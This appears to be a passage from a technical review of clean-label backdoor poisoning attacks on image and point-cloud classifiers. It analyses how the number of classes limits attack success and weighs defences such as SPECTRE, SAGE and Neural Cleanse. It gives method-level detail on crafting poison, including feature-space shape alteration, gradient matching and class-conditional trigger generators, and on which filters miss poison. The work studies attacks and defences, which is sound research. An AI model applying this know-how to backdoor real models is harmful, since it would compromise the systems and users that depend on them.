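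### A cleaner test

None of these experiments changes only the number of classes. The following test would come much closer. It is this reference's own suggestion and does not come from the papers above.

One way to test this is to poison some of the 500 images in one CIFAR-100 class, the target, and use the same poisoned files in every run. The other 99 classes can then be merged into broader ones by changing their labels, without adding or removing images. The 99 classes can be divided evenly in several ways.

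| How the other 99 classes are grouped | Classes (K) | Training images in each merged class | Training images in the target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left separate | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 33 groups of three | 34 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 9 groups of eleven | 10 | 5,500 | 500 |
| 3 groups of 33 | 4 | 16,500 | 500 |

Every row has the same m, m/N and m/N_t, the same maximum number of images the attacker could poison, and the same source images. The rows differ only in the number of labels and in which images share a label.

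The experimenter should measure success on the same 9,900 test images each time, averaging over the original 99 source classes so that merging doesn't change how much each one counts. The results would be easiest to interpret with a fixed trigger such as the checkerboard or SIG. For Narcissus or COMBAT, the attacker should make the trigger only once, because recomputing it after every merge would change the poison along with K. The number of poisoned images should be low enough for the attack to succeed about half the time with all hundred classes, since starting at 96% would leave almost no room for improvement. It would also be sensible to use several target classes, because success on IN-100 varied from 79.25% to 87.63% between targets with everything else unchanged.

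The ceiling can't cause success to change between the rows, because the target class makes up 1% of the data in every row, even when K = 4. The variety of source images can't cause a change either, so if success does change, the labels must be responsible in some way.

Extra labels could weaken the attack at K = 100 by giving the model more wrong classes to choose from, as may have happened on Cars. But they could also strengthen it. Given an image of a truck, a model with one broad vehicle class can put all its confidence in that class, while a model with separate classes for pickup trucks, buses and tractors may split its confidence among them, so the target class would need less confidence to become the top prediction. The effect might depend on how the experimenter groups the classes, so the test should include both groups of similar objects and random groups.

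Merging also makes the class sizes unequal, which the experimenter would have to control for. At K = 10, each of the other classes has eleven times as many training images as the target. Models tend to favour large classes, as the long-tailed experiments showed, so merging would make the target harder to reach for a reason unrelated to the number of labels. Repeating each run with logit adjustment, the correction Pang and colleagues used for unequal classes, would show how much this matters. If success rises as classes are merged despite the imbalance, the case that extra labels weaken the attack is strong, whereas the imbalance alone could explain a fall in success.

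Each row also needs two measurements from a model trained without poison. The first is how often the model assigns triggered images to the target class, since the trigger might have some effect of its own when there are only a few classes. The second is the model's accuracy on ordinary images of the target class. Merging classes makes the overall task easier, and if the target class also becomes easier to recognise, its natural features will compete more strongly with the trigger.

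The same procedure would help explain the decline Wei and colleagues found. An experimenter could keep all of ModelNet40 and the same poisoned keyboards, and merge the other 39 classes into three groups of 13. If PointCBA stayed near 31% after allowing for the imbalance, the extra labels didn't weaken it, and the extra shapes that came with them would be the likelier cause.

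## Can poisoning other classes remove the limit?

A clean-label attacker who wants "bird" predictions has to put the trigger on examples of birds. Researchers have tried two ways of using the other classes as well, without changing any labels. One is to train the model to treat the trigger as evidence against a class, by putting it on examples of all the other classes. The other is to poison every class with its own trigger and choose at test time which trigger to use.

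### A trigger that means "not a keyboard"

Wei and colleagues took the first route in PointNCBW, their watermark for point clouds. If the target class is "keyboard", a negative trigger should make the network stop recognising keyboards. The network learns this from shapes that carry the trigger and are correctly labelled as something else, such as "chair" or "lamp". Every class except "keyboard" can supply these shapes, so with forty equally sized classes the ceiling on the global poisoning rate rises from 2.5% to 97.5%.

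Simply adding the trigger to ordinary chairs doesn't work, and the loss function shows why. For a class j that is not the correct one, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is

∂L/∂z_j = p_j

where z_j is the model's score for class j and p_j is the probability it gives that class. A training step on a marked chair therefore lowers the keyboard score in proportion to how much the chair already looks like a keyboard. If the network gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.001, it has almost nothing to correct and learns almost nothing about the trigger. If the chair looked enough like a keyboard to get 0.6, the push would be 600 times as large, and some of it would go into treating the trigger as evidence against "keyboard".

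Wei and colleagues therefore alter the shapes before adding the trigger, so that a network represents them as similar to the target class. The network then trains on varied shapes that resemble keyboards but have other labels. The trigger is their common feature, so the network can fit the labels by learning that the trigger rules out "keyboard".

If we treat the other 39 classes as a single class called "not a keyboard", PointNCBW is an ordinary clean-label attack with that merged class as its target. The poisoned examples all come from the merged class, and PointNCBW alters them to resemble keyboards, much as Turner and colleagues distorted images of the target class before adding their trigger. The limit on how many examples can be poisoned is high because the merged class contains nearly all the data.

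### Moving the shapes in feature space

The alteration relies on a surrogate model. Let g(x) be the surrogate's features for a shape x, taken from its second-to-last layer, and let D_t now stand for a random sample of target-class shapes. For each shape x_s that they intend to poison, Wei and colleagues look for the alteration p that solves

minimise (1/|D_t|) Σ ‖g(p(x_s)) − g(x_t)‖, summed over x_t in D_t

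This is the average distance in feature space between the altered shape and the sampled members of the target class.

They first rotate the whole shape. They try 30 random orientations, keep the one with the smallest distance and improve it in 30 small steps. Networks for point clouds are sensitive to rotation, and Wei and colleagues suggest this is because many of them keep only the largest value of each feature across all points. If so, a rotation that misleads one network should often mislead another.

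The method then shifts individual points in 20 steps, minimising the same distance plus a penalty on the size of the shifts. Each step carries over the direction of earlier ones, which helps keep the shifts from depending on quirks of the surrogate. Finally, the method replaces randomly chosen points of the shape with the 50 trigger points and leaves the label unchanged.

Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately on ModelNet40, with PointNet as the surrogate. The table gives watermark success rates in percent for four victim networks. DGCNN and PointASNL are later point-cloud networks.

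| Alteration before adding the trigger | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointASNL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Point shifts only | 18.4 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Rotation only | 78.8 | 80.2 | 62.1 | 90.1 |
| Both | 82.1 | 81.4 | 65.5 | 95.8 |

The first row matches what the derivative predicts. It also rules out that the 50 extra points confuse a network by themselves, because the trigger was present at test time in that row too. Rotation accounts for most of the success rate, and the point shifts add only 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points. Across all sixteen pairings of these four networks as surrogate and victim, the full method's success rate ranged from 64.8% to 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reliance on rotation is a weakness, since a future network insensitive to orientation would be harder to watermark this way.

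Another variant shows that removing the one-class limit isn't enough. It replaces the rotation and point shifts with a ball of extra points, placed wherever it brings the shape closest to the target class. The trigger is still negative and the poison comes from all the other classes. With PointNet, this variant succeeded 45.5% of the time on ShapeNetPart (16 classes), 32.3% on PartNet (24) and 33.9% on ModelNet40 (40). PointCBA did much better on ShapeNetPart and about as well on the other two, so a negative trigger did no better overall than a positive one when the alteration was poor. Wei and colleagues found that success rose steadily as the altered shapes got closer to the target class in feature space.

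### What the 80% measures

With the full alteration, PointNCBW succeeded 93.1% of the time on ShapeNetPart, 86.2% on PartNet and 82.1% on ModelNet40, again with PointNet. Its success rate also stayed above 80% in the ModelNet40 subset experiment, while PointCBA's declined. Wei and colleagues attribute this to PointNCBW's access to more than one class.

The experiments don't show that PointNCBW's higher ceiling explains its advantage. In the main comparison, both methods altered 1% of the data, which is below PointCBA's ceiling, although PointNCBW could have altered far more. Its advantage must therefore come from something else.

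Part of the advantage may come from how the two success rates are defined. PointCBA succeeds when the network classifies a marked shape from another class as a keyboard, while PointNCBW succeeds when it classifies a marked keyboard as anything else. A network that guessed at random among forty classes would score 2.5% by the first definition and 97.5% by the second, compared with 10% and 90% for ten classes. Adding classes therefore lowers the score PointCBA would get by chance and raises the score PointNCBW would get.

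PointNCBW's networks classified ordinary shapes about as accurately as a clean network, so they were not guessing. But a trigger that merely disrupts how the network recognizes a shape would count as a success for PointNCBW and usually as a failure for PointCBA.

The two methods are also tested on different shapes. If lamps are added to the dataset, PointCBA must also make the model classify lamps as keyboards, while PointNCBW is still tested only on keyboards. If clean-label attacks weaken because the source classes are varied, PointNCBW should remain effective as classes are added, even if the 1/K ceiling has no effect.

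Testing PointCBA on a single source class, chosen in advance and kept the same as the dataset grows, would make the comparison fairer. If the attack's success rate still fell, the growing variety of test shapes couldn't be the reason.

For most attackers, PointNCBW would be a poor substitute for a positive trigger. It can stop a network from recognising a keyboard, but the attacker can't choose what the network will call it instead, and the trigger isn't meant to affect objects from other classes, such as chairs. Wei and colleagues consider the threat minor for these reasons, but that depends on the task. If a classifier's only classes are "malware" and "harmless", stopping it from recognising a malware file makes it let the file through.

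### Why a weak backdoor can be enough to prove ownership

A dataset owner only needs evidence that the trigger affects a suspect model in a way that it wouldn't affect a model trained without the dataset. This doesn't require controlling the suspect model's answers, and a modest effect can be convincing if it appears across enough samples.

In the test that Wei and colleagues designed, the owner takes m ordinary shapes from the target class and submits each one to the suspect model twice, with and without the trigger. Let P_b be the probability that the model gives the target class without the trigger, and P_v the probability with it. The owner runs a paired t-test, a standard test of whether the average difference between matched measurements is larger than chance would explain:

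H₀: P_b = P_v + τ
H₁: P_b > P_v + τ

Rejecting H₀ means the trigger lowers the probability by more than the margin τ, and the owner concludes that someone trained the model on the watermarked data.

The margin τ protects innocent developers from false accusations. With τ = 0, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ for a PointNet trained on clean ModelNet40 data, which would have been a false positive. The trigger lowered that model's probabilities by only 0.02 on average, but a paired test can detect a tiny drop if it is consistent. With τ = 0.2, the p-value was 1 for the clean model and about 10⁻⁵⁷ for a model trained on the watermarked data. The trigger lowered the second model's probabilities by 0.87 on average.

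Theorem 1 in the paper links this test to the watermark success rate, W. It assumes that the suspect model gives the target class a probability above ζ on every unmarked verification sample. The owner can then reject H₀ at significance level α if

√(m − 1) · (W + ζ − τ − 1) − t_α · √(W − W²) > 0

where t_α is the critical value of the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The first term measures how far the success rate exceeds the level it has to beat, and the second allows for chance variation in the sample.

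Suppose m = 100, ζ = 0.9 and τ = 0.2. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, t_α is about 1.66. If W = 0.4, the first term is √99 × 0.1, or about 0.995, and the second is 1.66 × √0.24, or about 0.813. The difference is 0.18, so a success rate of 40% passes. An attacker would want a higher rate, because the model would still classify 60 of every 100 marked keyboards correctly.

The lowest passing rate is 50% with 20 samples, 39% with 100, and 32.5% with 1,000. It approaches 30% as the number of samples grows, because W has to exceed 1 + τ − ζ however many samples the owner uses.

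These thresholds are rough because the proof treats the probability P_v as either 0 or 1, depending on whether the model misclassified the marked shape. Suppose a model gives every unmarked keyboard a probability of 0.95. The trigger lowers this to 0.45 for 40 of 100 keyboards, which the model then misclassifies, and leaves the other 60 unchanged. The success rate is 40%, so under the theorem the owner should win. But the average drop is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is no larger than τ, so the actual test would not reject H₀.

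The shortcut can also be too strict. With point shifts alone, PointNCBW succeeded only 18.4% of the time on PointNet. The theorem's condition can't hold at that rate with τ = 0.2, even if ζ is 1, yet the p-value was 0.01. The test can still succeed because a trigger may lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues pretrained a network on PartNet and then trained it on a quarter of the watermarked ModelNet40 data. The success rate was 25.1%, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁸.

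By the same reasoning, PointCBA might be good enough for verification too. With a positive trigger, the owner would test whether the probability of "keyboard" rises by more than τ on other shapes. If that probability starts no higher than 0.01, the condition becomes

√(m − 1) · (W − 0.01 − τ) − t_α · √(W − W²) > 0

PointCBA's lowest success rate in the main comparison was 31.3%. With 100 samples and τ = 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.02 − 0.77 = 0.25, so PointCBA would pass. This calculation takes the same shortcut as the theorem, and Wei and colleagues report no verification results for PointCBA that could confirm it. A fall in success rate from 65% to 31% doesn't necessarily make a watermark useless, but PointNCBW would still give the owner a much larger margin, and so stronger evidence from fewer queries.

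### Giving every class its own trigger

The second approach keeps the trigger positive. The attacker adds a bird trigger to some bird images, a truck trigger to some truck images, and so on for all K classes. At test time, the attacker can make the model assign an image to any class by adding that class's trigger.

Giving each class its own trigger doesn't lift the limit for any single target. The bird trigger still appears only on birds, so the model can learn it from at most the number of bird images in the dataset. The total share of poisoned data can rise to 100%, but only because the attacker is running K separate one-class attacks. The attacker also needs to alter examples of every class, which a dataset's owner can easily do but a contributor of bird photographs can't.

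In *FFCBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe their attack as the first successful clean-label attack of this kind. The earlier *Flareon* (2022) describes an attack that can redirect inputs from any class to any other without changing labels, but the attacker modifies the code that crops and distorts training images, which a data poisoner cannot do. Huynh and colleagues also built an any-class version of COMBAT before *FFCBA*.

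The clearest precedent is a data-poisoning attack called PPT, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*. They train a clean classifier and use it to calculate a small change to each chosen image that makes the classifier more confident of the image's own label. At test time, they calculate the change that favours whichever label they want. (They call a trigger positive or negative according to its effect on a clean model, whereas Wei and colleagues use the words for what a model learns from the poisoned data.)

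The table gives PPT's clean-label success rates, averaged over every possible target. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | 10% of the data poisoned | 50% of the data poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 10 | 86.83% | 87.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.22% | 96.68% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39.83% | 42.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 24.01% | 55.57% |

PPT succeeded with ten classes but not with many. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of backdoors, since a model with 200 classes has to learn 200 of them.

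These results also help separate the explanations. When an attacker poisons the same fraction of every class, the global and in-class rates are equal for any K, so the 1/K ceiling disappears, but success still fell. At the 10% rate, the number of poisoned images per class shrank from 500 on CIFAR-10 to about 50 on Tiny-ImageNet, so a shortage of examples could be part of the reason. A simple effect of K is less likely, because the second column of results shows that with half the data poisoned, the attack did better on Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes than on GTSRB's 43. GTSRB is also the dataset on which extra poison barely helped SIG, so traffic signs may be a hard case for reasons unrelated to their number of classes.

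### How FFCBA makes its triggers

Yin and colleagues begin with four requirements for triggers. A trigger must be effective, meaning that the model learns it even though the image's own content already supports the label. Triggers for the same class must be consistent, so that the model can learn them as one signal, and triggers for different classes must be specific enough that the model doesn't confuse them. Each trigger should also correlate with the natural features of its class, so that ordinary images of birds, for example, strengthen the model's response to the bird trigger and the attacker needs less poison.

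The effectiveness requirement addresses the competition between trigger and content that Turner and colleagues described. The last requirement turns that competition to the attacker's advantage, as Narcissus does. Specificity is the requirement that should get harder to meet as K grows, because a hundred triggers must be distinguishable under the same limit on visible change.

To meet all four, Yin and colleagues train a class-conditional autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then produces an output of the same size. This one takes an image and a list of K numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks the desired class, and produces a faint pattern of noise to add to the image. One network can therefore make triggers for every class, and each trigger varies with both the class and the image.

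Training uses a clean proxy (surrogate) model and three penalties. The first is high when the proxy doesn't assign the noisy image to the desired class. The second is high when that image's features are far from the class average, which keeps the triggers for a class consistent. The third limits visible changes to the image.

FFCBA has two versions, which train the autoencoder on different images. The simpler version, FSBA, uses images of the desired class. It first obscures each image by adding an exaggerated copy of the fine detail from another random picture, which makes the proxy less likely to recognise it. The autoencoder then learns to produce noise that returns the image to its original class. FSBA is quick, but its noise tends to work well only on victim networks similar to the proxy. With a ResNet-18 proxy on CIFAR-10, FSBA succeeded 99.75% of the time on another ResNet-18 but 74.14%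 on a vision transformer.

The other version, FMBA, uses images from all the other classes. The autoencoder learns noise that makes the proxy classify trucks, frogs and ships as birds. It then trains briefly on real birds, because the attacker will poison bird images. With a hundred equal classes, FMBA has 99 times as many images for each target, and it trains the noise for the same task that the trigger must perform at test time. Its success rate was above 99% on every network tested.

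Yin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why FMBA should work. They argue that different classes have features of similar strength, so noise that can hide a truck's features should also hide a bird's. Their derivation requires images within a class to be about equally similar to one another. They say this holds for some datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, but they ran their experiments on others. The evidence for FMBA is therefore its experimental results rather than this argument.

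The penalties matter more for FSBA than for FMBA. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a VGG19 victim, removing the first penalty reduced FSBA's success rate to 64.68%, and removing the second reduced it to 82.70%. FMBA's success rate still exceeded 95% in both cases.

### Five pictures per class

Yin and colleagues tested FFCBA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 (100 classes) and Animals90 (90 animal classes), poisoning 0.4% of the data each time. With a ResNet-18 proxy and either a ResNet-18 or a VGG19 victim, both versions of the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three datasets and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. There was no sign of a decline in the success rate between ten classes and a hundred.

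They divide the poison equally among the classes, so poisoning 0.4% of the data poisons 0.4% of an average class. On CIFAR-10, that is 200 images in total and 20 per class. If ImageNet100 is about the size of IN-100, the same rate is about 517 images in total and only five per class.

The checkerboard attack on IN-100 had the same global poisoning rate as FFCBA, but all its poison was in one class. FFCBA apparently succeeded more often with about a hundredth as many poisoned images per target.

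The 0.4% poisoning rate is harder to reconcile with Animals90. At that rate, a class needs 250 training images to receive one poisoned image, so ninety classes would need 22,500. Yin and colleagues don't give the dataset's size, but all but one of their accuracy figures for it match a whole number of correct answers out of 900, which suggests a test set of 900 images. A training set 25 times as large would be unusual. If the training set was smaller, dividing the poisoned images equally would leave less than one per class, and some of the ninety target classes may have had none. Either the true rate was higher or FFCBA's triggers can work on classes that have no poisoned images of their own.

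For comparison, Yin and colleagues extended Narcissus and COMBAT to every class by generating triggers from different random starting points. The extended attacks averaged 11.13% and 15.3%, respectively. Their explanation is that the noise patterns for different classes are too similar for the model to match each one to its class.

Too few poisoned images could also explain these scores. If the extended attacks used 0.4% of CIFAR-10, they had 20 images per class, the same number that Yang and colleagues allowed when they aimed Narcissus and COMBAT at one class. Both attacks scored below 7% in those tests, even though the model had no other triggers to confuse with theirs. A single-target run at the same poisoning rate would show how much of the failure is due to adding the other targets.

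### Learned backdoor or adversarial effect?

It is unclear how much of FMBA's 99% success rate, achieved with five poisoned images per class, comes from what the model learned from the poison. Like the triggers in the early version of COMBAT, FMBA's triggers may also fool clean models, because its autoencoder is trained using a clean model.

Yin and colleagues checked this on ImageNet100. They trained FMBA's autoencoder with a ResNet-18 proxy and applied the triggers to clean models of two other types.

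| Victim network | Success on a clean model | Success on a poisoned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 29.72% | 99.34% |
| DenseNet-121 | 27.28% | 99.46% |

Poisoning added about 70 percentage points in each case, so most of the success in these two tests comes from a learned backdoor. But even before poisoning, the triggers worked considerably more often than the 1% expected from random guessing among a hundred classes. The poisoned images only had to strengthen an existing response, which may be why so few were enough.

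The check doesn't include a victim with the same architecture as the proxy, where the head start should be largest. Huang and colleagues measured the head start for PPT's triggers on a clean PreResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. Triggers made with a different type of network fooled it between 40.89% and 61.36% of the time, while those made with another PreResNet18 fooled it 75.52% of the time. Poisoning 1% of the data, apparently with wrong labels, raised the success rate from 75.52% to 96.52%, so more than three-quarters of the final rate was available without a backdoor. The same could be true of much of FFCBA's success rate when a ResNet-18 is both proxy and victim. The published check doesn't cover FSBA, CIFAR-10 or Animals90 either.

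A further experiment could show whether poisoning other classes helps the target. The attacker would poison 99 of the hundred classes, leave the bird images clean and then try the bird trigger. If it succeeded about 28% of the time, as on a clean model, each class would depend on its own poison and the one-class limit would still apply. A much higher rate would mean that the model had learned to respond to the autoencoder's noise in general, so that poison in one class strengthened the triggers for others. The limit on poisoned birds would then matter much less, because the attacker could make up for it by poisoning images from other classes.

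## What stealth costs in images

FFCBA might alter only about five images in an ImageNet100 class of more than a thousand. Researchers would call that stealthy, but they use the word for four properties: correct labels, small visible changes, few altered images, and the ability to get past automated checks. An attack can have some of these and lack others. The checkerboard attack that Yang and colleagues ran on IN-100 keeps every label correct and changes no colour value by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, but it alters 40% of the target class.

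Each property has a price. For correct labels, it is the competition between the trigger and the image's own content.

How much success an attack loses by altering few images depends on the trigger. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, a paper on removing backdoors, tested Refool, a clean-label attack whose trigger looks like a reflection. With 80% of the target class poisoned, it succeeded 90.69% of the time on CIFAR-10 (3,606 images) and 64.76% on the 43 traffic-sign classes of GTSRB (1,620 images). On CIFAR-100, it stayed below 20% even when they poisoned the entire target class, about 450 images. This is a rare case of an attack that reached the one-class ceiling and still failed. It might have succeeded with a larger class, but the experiment can't show that.

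### Fainter in training, bolder in use

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of their checkerboard separately in the training and test images. Strengths in the table are out of 255.

| Dataset | Images altered | Training strength | Test strength | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 74.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 95.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 37.47% |
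| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 95.92% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 18 | 18 | 88.95% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 12 | 12 | 50.34% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 12 | 24 | 89.21% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 16 | 24 | 98.14% |

On IN-100, lowering the trigger budget from 18/255 to 12/255 both in training and at test time cut the success rate by almost 39 percentage points. Raising the test-time trigger to 24/255 while leaving the training images at 12/255 recovered the entire loss.

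On CIFAR-10, the strength of the trigger in training hardly mattered. With a test strength of 10/255, the attack succeeded 95.92% of the time after training at 4/255 and 95.72% after training at 10/255. Training strength mattered more on IN-100. With a test strength of 24/255, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time after training at 12/255 and 98% after training at 16/255.

In the simplified model of competition, a trigger 1.5 times as strong adds 1.5 times as much to the target class's score, which helps only if the weight w the model has learned is already well above zero. With SIG, the model had learned almost nothing about the trigger from 20 CIFAR-10 images, and amplification moved the attack's success rate from 0.36% to 0.37%. The stronger checkerboard didn't fool clean models more often either. Its success rate on a clean CIFAR-10 model was 5.18%, compared with 5.20% at normal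 strength.

Amplification moves the visible part of the attack from the training images to the images given to the trained model. This helps the attacker less if someone reviews those inputs, as a moderator might on a photo-sharing site.

### Changes that look natural

The BAAT attack edits an attribute such as hair colour and doesn't limit how much any pixel can change. In Yang and colleagues' reruns, it succeeded 83.30% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 93.40% on IN-100. The IN-100 rate is higher than the checkerboard's 83.76% without amplification. The edits are much easier to see when the original and altered pictures are side by side.

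A reviewer usually has no original to compare with, so an edited image only needs to look plausible. But a plausible edit can look suspicious when it is repeated. One person with purple hair attracts little attention, but several hundred in the same class might.

BAAT did much worse on the datasets with fewer classes, scoring 34.99% on CIFAR-10 and 37.01% on CelebA-8. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, and the amount of poison probably explains it. If BAAT used the same image counts as the other attacks, it altered 10% of the target class on CIFAR-100 and 40% on IN-100, but less than 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8.

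A trigger that people can't see can still change how a classifier reads an image. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* measures how confident a clean model remains in the correct class after the attacker adds the trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, that confidence was 0.33 for real photographs with existing pixel-level triggers and 0.45 for synthetic ones. The paper argues that these triggers are weaker on synthetic images because the natural features survive, so the model relies less on the trigger. InvLBA, which makes its change inside the image generator, lowered the confidence on synthetic images to 0.38.

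### Real objects as triggers

A digital trigger requires the attacker to edit the test image, which is difficult if the image goes straight from a camera to the classifier. A physical trigger is an object that someone can wear or put in the scene. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) showed that such a trigger can work even when the poisoned images are correctly labeled and never contain the object.

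Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a cat with a tennis ball as a koala. Photographs of cats with tennis balls and the label "koala" would teach the model this directly, but the labels would be wrong. Dao and colleagues instead add faint noise to real koala pictures. In their most successful version, gradient matching, they choose the noise much as Sleeper Agent does, by minimising

1 − cos(g_poison, g_trigger)

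where g_poison is the gradient from the altered koala pictures and g_trigger is the gradient from the mislabelled cat pictures. The result is near zero when both sets push the model's parameters in the same direction.

The experiments used a face classifier with 100 identities and an animal classifier with 46 species. Each attack altered 10% of the target class's images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network.

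| Object | Classes (K) | Images altered | Mislabelled photographs of the object | Gradient matching, correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 30 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 100 | 26 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 46 | 27 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 46 | 30 | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Keeping the labels correct barely reduced the attacks' success here, even with a hundred classes. But each attack only had to redirect images from one class, which is easier than redirecting every class. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture. In a separate test, noise made for a ResNet-18 succeeded 81.5% of the time on another ResNet-18 and at most 0.4% of the time on three other types of network.

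In the tennis-ball experiments, an attacker could alter fewer images by changing each one more. Altering 20% of the class with a budget of 4/255 gave a success rate of 68.9%. Altering 10% required a budget of 32/255 to reach a similar rate, 71.0%. Doubling the number of altered images therefore had about the same effect as raising the budget eightfold. More visible noise didn't always help, though. With 30% of the class altered, success peaked at 93.2% with a budget of 16/255 and fell to 87.1% at 48/255.

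Real objects such as sunglasses can activate a backdoor by accident because other people own them too, a problem that a secret pixel pattern largely avoids. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with photographs of ten volunteers, measured two kinds of accidental activation. When people other than the intended source wore the trigger, the model misidentified them as the target 12.5% of the time with the fake beard and 13.9% with sunglasses. When the intended person wore a similar object instead of the real trigger, the fake-beard backdoor activated 50.8% of the time and the sunglasses backdoor 0.7%.

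Dao, Le and colleagues then made their poison with an extra penalty for affecting other people. Misidentification of those people fell to 3.9% and 2.5%, but the look-alike beards still worked about half the time. The penalty uses photographs of the other people wearing the trigger, so the attacker has to collect more photographs as the number of classes grows. A classifier with thousands of identities would also have many more people who might set off the backdoor by accident and report it.

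### Checking the labels

Checking labels can't expose clean-label poison, and inspecting the images helps little. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and altered content.

Extra classes make label inspection harder mainly when the labels are wrong. Most people can tell a truck from a bird, but few could spot swapped labels on two similar species among a hundred.

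### Looking for outliers within a class

If the labels don't help identify the poisoned images, a defender can examine how a network represents the images. Poisoned bird images contain a trigger that other bird images lack, so they may form a separate group in feature space. Activation clustering divides each class's features into two groups and removes the smaller one. SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of each class's features and removes the images that deviate most in suspicious directions.

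Both methods work best when the poison is a small minority of its class, but at a fixed global poisoning rate, its share of the class grows as classes are added. If the attacker alters 0.4% of a balanced dataset, the altered images make up 4% of the target class with ten classes and 40% with a hundred. With more than 125 classes they would be the majority, and a filter that removed the smaller group would remove the clean images. Smaller classes also make the statistics less reliable. A ResNet-18 describes an image with 512 features, but a CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so the full sample covariance matrix can't be inverted.

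A very small number of altered images is also hard to detect, because they may not form a visible group. Yang and colleagues tested their attack against PoisonSpot, a 2025 defence designed for clean-label backdoors. On CIFAR-10, PoisonSpot found only 5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones. They could not run it on IN-100 because it needed too much memory. Beatrix, which looks for a mixture of two groups within a class, missed the attack on both datasets. Its score for the target class was 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on IN-100, far below its alarm threshold of about 7.39.

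Han and colleagues give the defender a little more information. Their method, SAGE, starts with a small set of images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100 to compare every other training image with this set, and computes

ĝ = Σ exp(τ·sim_j) g_j / Σ exp(τ·sim_j)

where sim_j is the similarity to verified image j, g_j is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches count. The defender removes any image for which ĝ is at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10, two confirmed poisons and two clean images from each class were enough, 22 in all.

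They compared SAGE with other filters against four clean-label attacks, each of which altered 10% of a CIFAR-10 class. Three of the attacks put familiar triggers on images that are hard to classify. FLARE, another recent filter, combines evidence from all of a network's layers. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, after retraining on the filtered data.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
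| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91.20 | 4.31 | 12.35 | 4.52 | 13.10 |
| Corner pattern, hard images | 89.70 | 89.15 | 89.59 | 6.99 | 27.20 |
| Blended pattern, hard images | 93.83 | 93.81 | 56.08 | 10.23 | 46.20 |
| SIG, hard images | 93.72 | 93.82 | 76.13 | 7.17 | 34.00 |

Activation clustering almost eliminated Narcissus but did nothing against the other three. FLARE stopped all four but removed so much data that the retrained models' clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%. SAGE kept clean accuracy above 92% and weakened every attack, but at least one backdoor still worked 46% of the time. SAGE also requires someone to have already found two poisoned images, which seems difficult given the annotators' results.

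SAGE may weaken as classes are added. With two clean images per class, the verified set would grow from 22 images to 402 for a dataset with 200 classes. Suppose an unknown image is equally similar to every verified clean image. The two confirmed poisons can then outweigh the clean images only if

sim_poison − sim_clean ≥ ln(K)/τ

The required similarity gap is 2.3/τ with ten classes and 5.3/τ with 200. These figures are only a rough guide because real clean images differ in how similar they are.

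The one test with 200 classes fits this calculation, but it used an attack without a trigger, which aims to make the model misclassify a single chosen image. SAGE detected all 500 of that attack's poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but only 126 of 250 on Tiny-ImageNet. Detecting those 126 still reduced the attack's success rate on Tiny-ImageNet from 30% to 10%.

Some backdoors still work after a filter removes most of the altered images, and the fewer images an attack needs, the more thorough the filter has to be. Dao, Le and colleagues tried several filters on a physical attack that succeeded 99.7% of the time. SPECTRE removed 72.97% of the altered images, but the success rate didn't change. The paper's percentages fit a total of 37 altered images, in which case the ten that SPECTRE missed were enough for the attack to work. An older filter called spectral signatures removed 97.30% and reduced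 the success rate to zero, but it also removed nearly a fifth of the clean images.

### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

A defender who has the trained model but not its training data can search for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, takes one class t at a time and looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn images from other classes into class t:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

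The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the mask m controls how much of the picture the pattern covers. Making a model classify a truck as a bird normally takes a large change to the picture. If a small mask is enough to make the model predict one particular class, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

The defender has to repeat the search for every class, 10 times for CIFAR-10 and 100 times for CIFAR-100. If the trigger works on only one source class, the defender may have to test every pair of source and target classes. With K classes, that is K(K − 1) searches, or 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

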